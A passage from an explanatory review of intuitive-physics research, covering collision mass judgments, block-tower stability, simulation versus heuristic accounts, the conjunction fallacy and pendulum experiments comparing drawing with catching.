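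They suggested that people follow whichever cue is more noticeable rather than combining both. This fits the results for perfectly bouncy collisions. When the moving object has a third of the other's mass, both leave at the same speed, so only the ricochet helps, and it correctly suggests that the moving object is lighter. At two thirds, the moving object still bounces back, but the heavier object leaves four times as fast. Judging the faster object to be lighter then gives the wrong answer, while the ricochet still gives the right one.

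The rules also explain why the bias favours the moving object. If the moving object doesn't bounce back, it can't overtake the object it struck, so the struck object must leave at least as fast. The speed rule then makes the struck object seem lighter, unless the two move off together. A moving object bounces back from a stationary one only if its mass divided by the other's is less than *e*. When *e* is 0.1, the struck object has to be more than ten times as heavy. Less bouncy collisions therefore leave people with only the misleading speed cue over a wider range of masses.

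Gilden and Proffitt tested their account with discs that struck each other off centre and moved apart at an angle. Twenty-four students each judged 48 collisions. In half of them, a panel hid the incoming disc until impact.

| | Incoming disc visible | Incoming disc hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incoming disc heavier | 87% correct | 94% correct |
| Struck disc heavier | 60% correct | 42% correct |

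Hiding the incoming disc's approach improved accuracy when that disc was heavier and reduced it when the struck disc was heavier. Gilden and Proffitt argue that a ricochet is less striking to people who have not seen the disc arrive, so they rely more on speed. In this experiment, the speed rule was right whenever the incoming disc was heavier and wrong whenever it was lighter.

In a further experiment, 12 other students watched collisions in which the speed difference, the ricochet, both or neither stood out. Students were right 83 percent of the time when only one cue stood out and 77 percent when neither did. When both stood out and pointed to different answers, accuracy dropped to 62 percent.

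The students also rated how different the masses were on a five-step scale. For two sets of collisions with identical mass ratios, the average rating was 2.1 when the discs' speeds differed greatly and 1.2 when the speeds were similar. So the students' impression of how much heavier one disc was depended on how noticeable the speed difference was.

The two rules do not explain all of people's judgments. In Sanborn and colleagues' collisions with almost no bounce, the moving object never rebounded and always ended up slower than the struck one, whatever the mass ratio. The rules therefore cannot explain why people chose the moving object as the heavier one more often as its relative mass increased. Gilden and Proffitt (1994) had earlier defended the rules in *Heuristic judgment of mass ratio in two-body collisions* by showing that ricochet and exit speeds explained the basic patterns in another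 team's data. Sanborn and colleagues instead propose that the bias arises because people apply correct mechanics to uncertain speeds.

People do better at judging whether a collision is physically possible. Kaiser and Proffitt (1987), in *Observers’ sensitivity to dynamic anomalies in collisions*, found that people were competent at distinguishing natural collisions from anomalous ones, with or without friction. A person can therefore do well on a test of this ability and still misjudge which object is heavier.

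People can also use the masses they infer. In *Intuitive physical reasoning about objects' masses transfers to a visuomotor decision task* (Neupärtl, Tatai and Rothkopf, 2020), students slid simulated pucks to a target by holding down a button, which they had to hold longer for heavier pucks. After watching 24 collisions between an unfamiliar puck and two familiar ones, the students adjusted their button presses to suit its mass. These collisions were perfectly bouncy, the condition in which Sanborn and colleagues found little bias.

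### How common the errors are

Of these errors, mistrust of barely stable stacks is the closest to universal. Bahr and colleagues found that almost every participant was more likely to say a stable stack would collapse the closer the upper cube was to a corner. Taking the majority answer would therefore not remove this error.

When the cues in a collision conflicted, people split into two camps over which disc was heavier. Each of Gilden and Proffitt's 12 students saw three such collisions four times, which makes 36 sets of four answers. In 22 of the sets, the student chose the same disc every time, and in another 11, only one answer differed. Most students thus had a fairly stable opinion. An average of their ratings could land near "equal" even though none of them rated the masses as equal.

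Many of the better-known errors, such as predicting that an object will follow a curved path out of a C-shaped tube, come from a minority of people. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* (2019) notes that the most common answers in many classic studies were consistent with Newtonian mechanics.

The evidence for the motor-object bias comes from sparse displays, usually plain squares or discs sliding across a screen. Real objects provide other clues to their mass, such as their size and material. People more often judge the visibly larger object in a collision to be heavier, according to a 1960 study that Sanborn and colleagues cite. Experiments with identical shapes can't show how much of the bias would remain with a real bowling ball and football. Training greatly reduces the bias, whereas feedback made no difference with the block towers.

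Hiding one of the objects after impact can reverse the bias. Sanborn (2014) tested this with 42 participants in *Testing Bayesian and heuristic predictions of mass judgments of colliding objects*. They were still right on 62 to 68 percent of these trials, depending on the condition, but in perfectly bouncy collisions they tended to judge whichever object had disappeared to be heavier. When the moving object vanished, they judged it heavier on about 85 percent of trials in which it was 20 percent lighter. When the struck object vanished, they judged the moving one heavier on only about a quarter of trials in which it was 25 percent heavier. When both objects stayed visible, the bias did not grow as the collisions became less bouncy, which contradicted earlier experiments and which Sanborn could not explain.

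## Do the errors come from false beliefs, shortcuts or uncertainty?

Researchers have proposed four main accounts of errors in intuitive physics. On the *wrong-theory* account, people hold a coherent but false theory of motion, such as the impetus belief. On the *fragments* account, they have many separate pieces of knowledge, and the look of a problem determines which piece comes to mind. On the *heuristics* account, they apply simple rules to visible features, such as "big overhangs fall" when judging a stack of blocks. On the *noisy-simulation* account, they run roughly correct physics in their heads, but on an uncertain picture of the scene, so they may wrongly say that a balanced stack will fall because they see the blocks' positions imprecisely.

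Several researchers now combine these accounts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports no strong consensus on which account is right.

### One theory or many fragments

A person with a single theory should give the same answer to problems with the same physics, but many people don't. In the plastic-tube experiment by Kaiser and colleagues, 28 of the 80 students drew the correct path for water leaving the tube but the wrong path for the ball. Only 6 did the reverse. Someone who believes in impetus can explain the difference by saying that water doesn't pick up curved impetus, as some students did, but each such exception makes the belief less like a single general theory.

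McLaren, Wood and McLaren (2013), in *Naïve Physics*, looked for such inconsistencies on purpose. Believers in impetus are supposed to think that a carried object has no impetus of its own and falls straight down when released, while an object moving freely carries on forwards. The researchers wrote eight problems about falling objects. In four of them, everyday memories seemed to agree with this theory, and in the other four they seemed to conflict with it. Psychology students picked one of five drawn paths for each. (The paper gives the number of students as 27, but its results contain 36 answers to each problem.)

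| Problem | Object was | Straight down or backwards | Forwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird drops an ice cream | carried | 25 | 11 |
| Plane drops a crate | carried | 30 | 6 |
| Swinging monkey drops a banana | carried | 16 | 20 |
| Cricket bowler drops the ball at the release point | carried | 4 | 32 |
| Cannonball flies off a cliff | free | 3 | 33 |
| Skier reaches a crevasse | free | 0 | 36 |
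| Skateboarder drops into a half-pipe | free | 25 | 11 |
| Water runs over a cliff | free | 5 | 31 |

The plane and the bowler make the clearest contrast. Both carry an object and let go of it, but the crate fell down or backwards in 30 of 36 answers, while the ball did so in only 4. The evidence from the free objects is weaker. McLaren and colleagues expected students to predict that the water would fall straight down, because people usually see waterfalls from the front, but few did. The skateboarder is arguably a different problem, since the wall of a half-pipe guides the board downwards.

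McLaren and colleagues conclude that people answer from memories of similar scenes and make up a reason afterwards. One student justified the skateboarder's path with "That's how skaters do it." If they are right, interviews in which people talk about impetus are poor evidence that a belief in impetus produced their answers.

People's knowledge can't be entirely fragmented, though. If each piece applied to only one kind of scene, skill at one physical task would predict little about skill at another. Mitko, Navarro-Cebrián and colleagues (2023), in *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics*, gave about 70 people five tasks: judging which way a tower will topple, following a hidden disc, comparing the weights of two colliding bowling balls, comparing the weights of two canisters by watching someone lift them, and predicting whether a rolling ball will knock an object off a platform.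 Scores on every pair of tasks were positively correlated, with coefficients from about 0.2 to 0.5. Differences in spatial reasoning and working memory did not explain these correlations. People therefore seem to use some general ability across physical tasks, but Mitko and colleagues point out that it could consist of simulation, rules or a mixture.

### Correct physics with uncertain positions

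Battaglia and colleagues proposed that people have something like the physics engine of a video game in their heads. To answer "Will this tower fall?", a person would:

1. estimate the position of each block, with some error;
2. run the physics forward from those positions and note whether the tower falls;
3. repeat this several times from slightly different positions, to allow for the uncertainty;
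4. answer with the share of runs in which the tower fell.

Consider a stack with three joints, where a joint is a place at which everything above rests on the block below. At each joint, the combined centre of mass of the blocks above lies 1 centimetre inside the edge over which they would tip. The stack is stable. Suppose the simulated distances vary around the true ones with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. A joint then holds in a run unless the error towards the edge exceeds 1 centimetre, which is half a standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability that it holds is

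Φ(1/2) ≈ 0.69,

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve lying below *z* standard deviations above its mean. The stack stands only if all three joints hold. If their errors are independent, the probability of that is 0.69³ ≈ 0.33. The stack falls in about two-thirds of the runs, so the person wrongly predicts a fall. The physics is correct and the errors at each joint average out to zero, but one bad joint is enough to bring the stack down.

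More runs would only make the mistake more consistent. Someone would say "stands" 33 percent of the time when answering from a single run, but only 21 percent of the time when taking the majority of five. Asking more people would not help either, because most would make the same mistake. Random errors in perception can therefore produce a systematic error in judgment. Better eyesight would help, because with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre the stack would stand in 60 percent of the runs.

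The figure of 0.33 is correct only if the errors are independent. If the whole stack looked shifted by the same amount, all the joints would hold or fail together and the probability would stay at 0.69. For real stacks, the probability is somewhere in between, since misjudging the top block's position shifts the estimated centre of mass at every joint below it.

This account can explain why people expected the delicately balanced tower to fall, and why people in Bahr and colleagues' experiment doubted the stability of a cube whose centre was near a corner of the cube below. A centre 1 centimetre from one edge seems supported with probability 0.69, but the probability falls to 0.69², or 0.48, when the centre is 1 centimetre from two edges.

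Noise cannot explain the curved-tube error. If someone simulated the ball correctly but was unsure of the direction in which it left the tube, the predicted paths would scatter to both sides of the right one, but they would all be straight rather than curved like the tube. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* suggests that people use different systems for deliberate reasoning and for perception and action, and that only the systems for perception and action have accurate physical knowledge. On this view, drawing a path on paper doesn't engage the simulation. The error would then be compatible with the simulation account, but the account would apply only to certain kinds of task.

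The same researchers tested whether people simulate liquids, which would take an enormous amount of computation to model exactly. People saw water or honey above a set of obstacles and predicted how much would end up on one side or in a cup. A simulation that treated the liquid as a collection of particles matched their answers better than a neural network or a rule that liquid moves downwards unless blocked. It needed about a hundred particles or fewer, while video games use thousands. If people do simulate liquids, they seem to do it very coarsely.

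### Uncertain speeds in collisions

Noise can also produce the motor-object bias, the tendency to judge the initially moving object heavier, without any false rule. Suppose an object arrives at velocity *u* and hits a stationary one, and the two leave at velocities *v*₁ and *v*₂. The formula for the mass ratio implies that the moving object is heavier exactly when *v*₁ + *v*₂ is greater than *u*. Writing *r* for the moving object's mass divided by the other's, and *e* for the bounciness of the collision, the difference is

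*u* − (*v*₁ + *v*₂) = *u*(1 − *r*)(1 + *e*)/(1 + *r*).

If the moving object arrives at 3 metres per second and has 80 percent of the other's mass, the difference is 0.67 metres per second in a perfectly bouncy collision, but only 0.37 when *e* is 0.1. Someone who underestimated the arrival speed by half a metre per second and got the other speeds right would still answer correctly for the bouncy collision, but would wrongly say that the moving object was heavier when *e* is 0.1. This fits the earlier finding by Sanborn and colleagues that the bias was larger in less bouncy collisions.

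Their "noisy Newton" model offers an explanation for the underestimate. It is *Bayesian*, meaning that it combines what people see with what they expected beforehand. Experiments on speed perception suggest that people expect slow movement more than fast, which pulls an uncertain estimate of the arrival speed towards zero. In the model, people's expectations about the sum of the two final velocities are looser, so the pull on that sum is weaker.

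Gilden and Proffitt proposed that people judge the lighter object to be the one that leaves faster or the one that bounces back. These two rules can also reproduce the ordinary bias, so Sanborn hid one of the objects after impact, a case where the rules and noisy Newton predict different results. If the moving object disappears, an observer cannot compare the final speeds or see a ricochet, so someone with only those rules would have to guess. Participants were right more often than chance, as noisy Newton predicted.

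The model also predicted that bounciness would affect judgments of mass in opposite ways depending on which object disappeared. In a bouncier collision, the struck object leaves faster, which an observer who can see only that object should take as a sign that the moving object was heavy. The moving object keeps less forward speed, which an observer who can see only that object should take as a sign that it was light. When the moving object disappeared, participants chose it as the heavier one 21 to 27 percentage points more often in perfectly bouncy collisions than in those with almost no bounce. When the struck object disappeared, they chose the moving one 25 to 29 points less often. Sanborn searched for settings of the model that would predict the reverse and found none, so the opposite result would have counted against the model.

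This is good evidence against the two rules as a full explanation, but it doesn't rule out other shortcuts. A weighted sum of the visible velocities reproduced all the main results. Its weights were about 0.8 for each final velocity and −0.1 for the arrival velocity, whereas a correct comparison would weight all three equally. Sanborn objects that nothing explains why people would have learned those weights, since accurate feedback should have taught them equal ones. People may also compare what they see with remembered collisions instead of using any laws of motion. That would give similar answers to noisy Newton but would be closer to the fragments account.

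### The conjunction fallacy

The strongest evidence against complete simulation is the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people judge that two events are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. Suppose someone simulates a falling ball 100 times and it lands on grass in 40 of the runs. The runs in which another ball hits it *and* it lands on grass are among those 40, so there can't be more than 40 of them, even if the simulated physics is badly wrong. With separate runs for each question, the joint event might sometimes occur in more runs by chance, but not on average.

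In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020) showed people 0.7-second clips of a sphere dropping towards a hole in a field while a cannonball flew across. People saw the same scene twice, mixed in with others. One time they rated the chance that the sphere would end up on the grass, and the other time they rated the chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass. The order of the two questions varied. Of the 60 participants, 72 percent gave the joint event a higher average rating.

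| Scene | People | Average rating, both events | Average rating, one event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sphere and cannonball | 60 | 44.7% | 37.4% |
| Same, with three different wordings | 180 | 46.5% | 39.4% |
| Two balls flying towards a bucket | 100 | 43.2% | 33.1% |
| Ball that may bounce off a backstop into a tube | 100 | 34.7% | 31.0% |
| Still tower with a block of unknown weight | 100 | 44.8% | 40.0% |

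Ludwin-Peery and colleagues tried three wordings of the joint question, one of which asked about "both" events in reverse order, and the size of the effect hardly changed. This suggests that people were not misreading the question as "*if* the cannonball hits the sphere, how likely is it to land on the grass?", a reading that would make a higher rating logical. The researchers also argue that people who had misread the tower question in this way would have given ratings well above 50 percent.

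*A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* reports the conjunction fallacy in some physical set-ups but not in others. But people make other mistakes that a complete simulation should prevent. In *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021), participants often lost track of which object was which and put physical events in the wrong order.

### Leaving an object out

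Defenders of simulation replied that people may simulate only the objects that seem relevant. A question about where the sphere will land doesn't mention the cannonball, so someone might forget to move it. The joint question does mention it, so everyone includes it. Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, turned this idea into a formula. Let *h* be the chance that the cannonball hits the sphere, *a* the chance that the sphere lands on the grass if hit, *b* the chance that it does so if not hit, and *s* the chance that a person includes the cannonball when the question doesn't mention it. Their equations simplify to

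P(grass) = *b* + *sh*(*a* − *b*)

P(hit and grass) = *ha*.

With made-up values for *h*, *a* and *b*, the model gives these probabilities:

| | Sphere starts over the hole | Sphere starts over the grass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a hit (*h*) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Lands on grass if hit (*a*) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lands on grass if not hit (*b*) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Hit and grass | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Grass, cannonball always included (*s* = 1) | 0.57 | 0.75 |
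| Grass, cannonball included 87% of the time | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The fallacy appears in the left-hand column, where 0.56 is greater than 0.50. Forgetting the cannonball makes the grass seem less likely when the sphere is over the hole, because the sphere then needs a hit to reach the grass. Forgetting it doesn't have this effect when the sphere is over the grass, since the sphere would land there anyway.

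Bass and colleagues tested this with 60 new participants and 15 scenes, in which they varied the sphere's starting position and the cannonball's aim. Over all the scenes, people rated the joint event 5.9 percentage points *lower* than the single one, as logic requires. In the four scenes most like the original ones, they rated it 9 points higher. The model fitted best with *s* at 0.87, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the size of the difference across scenes. (The figure could mean that 87 percent of people always included the cannonball, that everyone included it 87 percent of the time, or something in between.)

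The fit is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but it is only indirect evidence of simulation. Bass and colleagues took *h*, *a* and *b* from the participants' own ratings, and someone who arrived at those ratings by rules of thumb, and sometimes forgot the cannonball, would show the same pattern. People also committed the fallacy at some starting positions where the model predicted little or none. The study tested only the cannonball scenes, and it is less obvious what someone would leave out of a still tower when the block in question is part of it.

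They suggest that partial simulation might also explain some errors found in older studies. People who expect an object dropped from a plane to fall straight down may be simulating the fall but leaving out the forward speed. If so, the error would come from an incomplete simulation, even though it looks like a false belief.

### One imagined object at a time

People may have little choice about leaving things out. *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (Balaban and Ullman, 2025) reports nine experiments with 313 people in total. Participants watched one or two animated balls bounce and then vanish, and judged when each would have hit the ground. With one ball, their estimates matched the real times well. With two, a model that moves one ball at a time fitted their answers better than a model that moves both together.

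The two models can predict very different response times. Suppose one ball would land 1 second after vanishing and the other after 1.5 seconds. Someone who imagined both balls moving at once, at normal speed, would respond at 1 second and at 1.5 seconds. Someone who imagined the first ball's whole path before starting the second would give the second response at 2.5 seconds.

Ullman had expected a limit of about three or four objects, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025). Offering money for correct answers made little difference. Participants did slightly better when the balls moved in tandem, and much better when both stayed visible until they landed. The limit therefore seems to apply to imagining movement rather than responding to two events.

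This is hard to reconcile with the simulation account of block towers, in which people simulate ten blocks moving at once, several times over. *A resource-rational model of physical abstraction for efficient mental simulation*, by Zhu, Hamrick and colleagues, proposes that people group objects into chunks when there are too many to simulate separately. Someone might then treat the top half of a tower as a single leaning object. The benefit of tandem movement fits this idea, but two balls moving together are much simpler than a collapsing tower, whose blocks scatter in different directions.

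### Simulation in some cases, rules in others

The disagreement may come partly from the scenes researchers choose. Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023), in *Integrating heuristic and simulation-based reasoning in intuitive physics*, point out that studies supporting simulation typically use complicated block towers, to which simple rules are hard to apply. They propose that people can use both simulation and simple rules, and look for a good enough answer with as little effort as possible.

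A pouring task suggests that people might switch from simulation to a shortcut when simulation would take too long. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation-Heuristics Dual-Process Model for Intuitive Physics*, asked people to predict how far a container would have to tilt before the marbles in it poured out, and found two distinct patterns of error. Simulation predicted people's answers well in simpler cases, but a simple linear rule did better once the simulation would have taken longer than a certain time. If this holds for other tasks, the cause of people's errors can change within a single test as the questions get harder.

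Response times are another clue, since simulating a long bounce should take longer than applying a rule. *Combining mental simulation and abstract reasoning explains people’s reaction time*, by Sosa, Gershman and Ullman, presents a model that can either simulate a ball's path or reason that the ball can't pass through a solid table. The same researchers developed this approach further in *Blending simulation and abstraction for physical reasoning* (2025).

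However, people don't always take a shortcut when one is available. In *Thinking inside the box*, participants predicted which of two goals a moving ball would reach first. In some scenes, walls enclosed the ball with one of the goals, so it could not reach the other. Participants didn't need information about the ball's motion to answer correctly in these scenes, but they still responded faster when they had it, so they seem to have been simulating the ball's motion anyway.

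Brain research has not settled the question either. Neuroscientists have identified a network of regions that might carry out physical simulation. A 2026 symposium at the Vision Sciences Society, *Intuitive physical reasoning in brains, minds, and machines*, still listed as open questions what those regions compute and whether people need them for physical reasoning.

### When people and a machine get the same score

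Suppose people and an AI system both get 66 percent of the answers right on a block-tower test. The four accounts explain the human score differently, so they make different predictions about what would happen if the test changed.

If people apply a wrong theory, they score 66 percent because the theory gives the right answer for about that share of the towers. A different set of towers could raise or lower their score a lot without any change in their understanding. A machine with the same score shares the theory only if it fails on the towers where the theory fails. If people use heuristics instead, the mix of towers matters for a similar reason. People who think tall stacks fall will do well on a test where most tall stacks fall, and so will a machine that has learned the same rule from its training data.

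The total score means even less under the fragments account, which predicts that people's answers depend on what the scene reminds them of. Redrawing the blocks as plates in a sink could change the human score without changing the mechanics. A machine's score might also change, but it would depend on the scenes in its training data, which may not be the ones people know best.

If people simulate correctly but are uncertain about positions, their score of 66 percent reflects the test's narrow margins more than any gap in their understanding of physics. Widening the margin at each joint of the three-joint stack from 1 to 5 centimetres would raise the share of simulated runs in which the stack stands from 33 to 98 percent, and people would nearly always judge it correctly. A machine that knew every position exactly but reasoned from a false rule could still make the same mistake even with the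 wider margins.

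## Does performance depend on how the question is asked?

A researcher can set the same physics problem as a diagram to draw on, an animation to judge or a ball to catch, and the mistakes people make can depend on the form. Smith, Battaglia and Vul (2018), in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, gave the same students one problem in three forms. Most of the students drew the wrong path for a falling ball, but when they tried to get the ball into a bucket, their responses were close to what correct physics would predict. If people had a single store of physical knowledge, right or wrong, they should have made similar mistakes in each form.

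### One pendulum, three tasks

In 1981, Caramazza, McCloskey and Green showed college students diagrams of a ball swinging on a cord and asked what path it would take if the cord were cut. About 75 percent answered incorrectly.

The right answer depends on where the ball is in its swing. At either end of the swing it is momentarily still, so it falls straight down. Anywhere else, it keeps the velocity it had at the moment of the cut and follows a parabola. If a 1.5-metre cord swings out to 35 degrees on each side, the ball passes its lowest point at

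*v* = √(2*gL*(1 − cos 35°)) = √(2 × 9.8 × 1.5 × 0.181) ≈ 2.3 metres per second.

Suppose a bucket stands 1 metre directly below the lowest point of a ball's swing. A ball released at the lowest point takes 0.45 seconds to fall and lands 1.04 metres to the side of the bucket. A ball released at the end of its swing drops straight down and lands 0.86 metres to the side of the bucket.

Smith and colleagues showed students a pendulum like this on a computer screen. In the *catching* task, a picture of a knife marked where the cord would be cut, and the students used a mouse to slide the bucket to where they thought the ball would land. In the *releasing* task, the bucket stayed still and the students clicked to cut the cord at the right moment. After one practice trial per task, they could not see the ball fall and learned only whether it had landed in the bucket, so they had to predict its path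 rather than follow it by eye. Each task had 48 versions, which the students repeated five times. The bucket in each releasing trial stood where the ball landed in the corresponding catching trial.

Afterwards the students drew the ball's path on four printed diagrams based on the 1981 ones. The researchers fitted a straight line or a curve to each drawing and noted where the fitted line would cross the three bucket heights used in the other tasks, which gave 12 imaginary bucket positions per student. Thirty-five students took part, and the researchers excluded three who often seemed to be responding at random.

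### The calibrated model and its rivals

To work out what the students were relying on, Smith and colleagues built five models that differ only in their forward model, which predicts the ball's motion. All five use the same rules to turn that prediction into a response. When catching, the model puts the bucket at the predicted landing point, with random error that grows with the height of the fall. When releasing, it cuts at the middle of the period in which it predicts a cut would send the ball into the bucket, with some error in timing.

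The *calibrated* model applies Newton's equations for a falling object to the ball's position and velocity at the cut. It also assumes that people are unsure how far behind the screen the pendulum hangs. A small pendulum nearby and a large one far away can look the same size, but a ball falling from the distant one would cross the screen more slowly. The model therefore treats uncertainty about distance as uncertainty about the strength of gravity on the screen.

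The four rivals use no such equations:

| Rival model | Path after the cut |
| --- | --- |
| Angled | Straight line, at an angle that depends on the cord's angle and the direction of the swing |
| Outward | Straight line that roughly continues the line of the cord |
| Straight down | Vertical line |
| Impetus | A fixed distance further along the arc, then straight down |

Smith and colleagues had to devise the alternatives to the correct parabola themselves, because earlier work mostly described people's mistaken ideas in words. The first three reproduce patterns that people draw. They use only straight lines, because an alternative with a suitable curve would be hard to distinguish from the parabola.

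### A high correlation can hide a bias

The table gives the main results for the 32 students. The catching and releasing results are based on students' average responses to each trial, and the drawing results are based on the imaginary bucket positions.

| Correlation | Catching | Releasing | Drawing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responses with the calibrated model | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.946 |
| Responses with the true answers | 0.969 | 0.989 | 0.946 |
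| Students' errors with the model's errors | 0.92 | 0.93 | −0.41 |
| One student's errors with other students' errors | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

Even the drawings look good on the first two rows, because correlation measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Someone who always put the bucket at 80 percent of the correct distance from the centre would correlate perfectly with the truth but miss whenever the ball landed far enough out. The drawings' correlation is also high because the four release points were easy to tell apart, so the model could do well just by distinguishing them.

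The third row is a better test, because it compares only the mistakes. In the catching task, students tended to put the bucket too close to the centre. In the releasing task, they often sent the ball past the bucket, except near the edges of the screen. One wrong assumption can produce both errors, even though they look like opposites. Suppose a student overestimates gravity by 20 percent. If the cut comes at the lowest point, the student expects the ball to land 0.95 metres from the centre instead of 1.04, and puts the bucket 9 centimetres too close. If the bucket is fixed at 1.04 metres, the same student expects the ball to fall short after a cut at the lowest point, so they wait a moment longer and send it too far.

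The calibrated model made errors very similar to the students' in both tasks, which is much stronger evidence than the values of 0.988 and 0.998. The errors in the drawings tended to be in the opposite direction.

Smith and colleagues compared the calibrated model with its rivals using the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable parameters. The calibrated model beat the angled model by 2,981 points, the impetus model by 3,345 and the other two by more than 14,000 each. These leads are decisive when added up over about 15,000 responses, but a few trials per person would not have been enough to separate the calibrated model from its nearest rivals.

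### The same students, sorted twice

Averaged responses can match correct physics even if few individuals reason that way. Smith and colleagues therefore found the model that best fitted each student's catching and releasing, and asked three people who did not know the hypothesis to sort the drawings into types.

| What the student drew | Calibrated model fitted best | A rival fitted best |
| --- | --- | --- |
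| Roughly correct paths | 5 | 2 |
| Angled straight lines | 12 | 0 |
| Outward lines | 1 | 1 |
| Straight down | 1 | 0 |
| No recognisable pattern | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 24 | 8 |

The calibrated model fitted 24 of the 32 students best, but only 7 students drew roughly realistic paths, and only 2 got all four diagrams right. The 7 who drew well were no more likely than the others to act in line with the calibrated model (5 of 7, compared with 19 of 25). The eight students best fitted by a rival model did not draw the paths that model predicts either. The class therefore did not divide neatly into those who understood falling objects and those who didn't.

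Students' catching responses also predicted their own drawings poorly, with an average correlation of 0.17. Some of that weakness must come from the drawings, because there were only four per student and many stopped short of the bucket heights, so the researchers had to extend them. When the researchers used four of a student's catching responses to predict the fifth in the same situation, the average correlation was 0.52. That test had equally few types of trial, so lack of data doesn't seem to explain all of the gap.

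### Seeing the ball move

The students had watched a moving pendulum in the first two tasks but drew on a still diagram. In a second experiment, Smith and colleagues tested whether this was why the drawings were worse. They had 67 other students draw paths on a screen with a mouse. About half first watched the pendulum swing to the point of the cut, and the rest saw only the final still image.

Watching the swing changed what students thought the ball was doing at the moment of the cut. When the ball was cut loose at the lowest point, students who saw the swing more often drew it moving sideways, which is correct, while those who saw only the still image more often drew it dropping straight down, as if it had been hanging motionless. But when the ball was cut loose at the end of the swing, where it stops for an instant, students who saw the swing tended to draw it continuing to move. Only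 6 percent of them drew the correct vertical drop, compared with 24 percent of those who saw the still image.

At the other three points, fewer than a third of the students in each group drew the correct curve, with no detectable difference between the groups. Seeing the motion gave students better information about speed in one case and misled them in another, but they did not draw more accurate parabolas.

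An older result seems to conflict with this, but it came from a different kind of task. In *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985) found that adults picked the correct path in the curved-tube problem more often when they saw each version of the event in motion than when they saw still pictures of the paths. These adults also watched the ball after it left the tube, so they only had to recognise natural motion, whereas the pendulum students saw what happened before the cut and had to produce the rest. Even with motion, some women in the 1985 experiments still chose a curved path.

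Animation doesn't always help people judge physics accurately, even when they see the whole event. Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992) concluded in *Influence of animation on dynamical judgments* that animation leads to accurate judgments when only one dimension of information matters to the physics. A falling ball can be treated as a single moving point, but a wheel also has a size, shape and spin to consider.

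Sometimes the moving display is misleading. In experiments that Vicovaro reviews, McCloskey, Washburn and Felch showed people films and animations of an object falling from a moving carrier. About half said they saw it fall straight down, although it curved forward. The researchers think viewers judged the object's motion relative to the carrier, which stayed above it. People could pick up the straight-down belief by watching scenes like these.

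Imagining motion also has mixed effects. In a study by Schwartz and Black, people were better at predicting the surface of the water in a tilted glass when they imagined tilting the glass themselves. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson told some adults to imagine the ball leaving the tube, but this did not improve their choices among the still pictures.

### Richer displays

Many older studies used sparse animations, such as a plain shape sliding down a line on a blank screen. Ceccarelli, La Scaleia and colleagues (2018), in *Rolling Motion Along an Incline*, suspected that this sparseness was why people who easily intercept rolling balls seem so poor at judging how the balls should roll. They built a 3D virtual laboratory with a textured ball on a ramp, and added furniture and human figures to show the scale.

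A solid ball that rolls without slipping down a ramp at angle θ accelerates at

*a* = (5/7)*g* sin θ.

A ball rolling down a ramp accelerates at 2.3 metres per second squared if the slope is 19 degrees and at 6.1 if it is 60 degrees. In one experiment, 15 people saw the ball roll with a given acceleration and adjusted the slope until the motion looked natural. In another, people adjusted the acceleration to suit a given slope. Both groups were fairly accurate, though they did better when the starting slope and acceleration happened to match. A third experiment ruled out such matches, and people were still generally accurate.

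These people were accurate when judging rather than catching, so accurate intuitive physics is not limited to action. They also had far more chances to make adjustments than most test participants, averaging 23 before each decision in the first experiment.

In an earlier study by Rohrer, most people preferred animations in which a ball's speed wrongly depended on how steep the ramp was at that point. But Rohrer used curved ramps and Ceccarelli and colleagues used straight ones, so the richer display may not be the only reason their participants did better. Realism doesn't remove every error, since people overestimate the effect of weight on falling speed even after handling the real objects.

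### Catching a real ball

The mouse tasks involved very little body movement. Jennings and Davies tested real catching with the curved tube, using separate groups of 22 to 24 students. Of the students who drew the ball's path on paper, 62.5 percent got it wrong. Those who reached for a real ball as it left the tube did best.

Jennings and Davies had expected the group that looked at the real tube and picked a printed path to come in between, but that group did worst. Seeing the real object was evidently not enough to help. The comparison has weaknesses besides the different scoring of each task. The groups were small, and the researchers assigned students to them in a set order rather than at random.

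A successful catch doesn't always require a correct prediction. Jennings and Davies describe a theory that baseball fielders run so that the ball appears to move in a straight line at a steady speed, and so reach the right place without working out where it will land. In virtual reality, fielders can even catch balls whose paths break the laws of physics. The pendulum students couldn't have used the fielders' strategy because they couldn't see the ball fall. Their results are better evidence of how well people predict motion than catching is, even though catching is more lifelike.

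Other studies report that people's actions reflect physics more accurately than their judgments do. Lacquaniti and Maioli found in 1989 that people catch a falling ball at the right moment whatever its mass, although many expect heavy balls to fall much faster. In a 2021 study by Neupärtl and colleagues, people propelled real pucks of different masses towards targets in virtual reality, and their actions fitted Newtonian physics. When others did the task on a monitor by pressing keys, a simplified rule fitted their actions better than Newtonian physics did.

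But people make some of these errors in action too. McCloskey, Washburn and Felch asked people to walk along a straight path and drop a ball onto a target on the floor. About half let go directly above the target and missed. About half of those who answered on paper made the corresponding error, so acting gave no obvious advantage. Krist found no gap between action and judgment in a similar task with children and adults. The curved pushes in the 1983 puck experiment were also errors of action.

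The size of the gap therefore depends on the physical problem. Changing the task greatly changed the results for pendulums but made little difference for balls dropped by someone walking. The title of the paper by Smith and colleagues places the differences "between tasks, not domains", which is too strong if it means that the physical situation hardly matters.

### Why drawing might be harder

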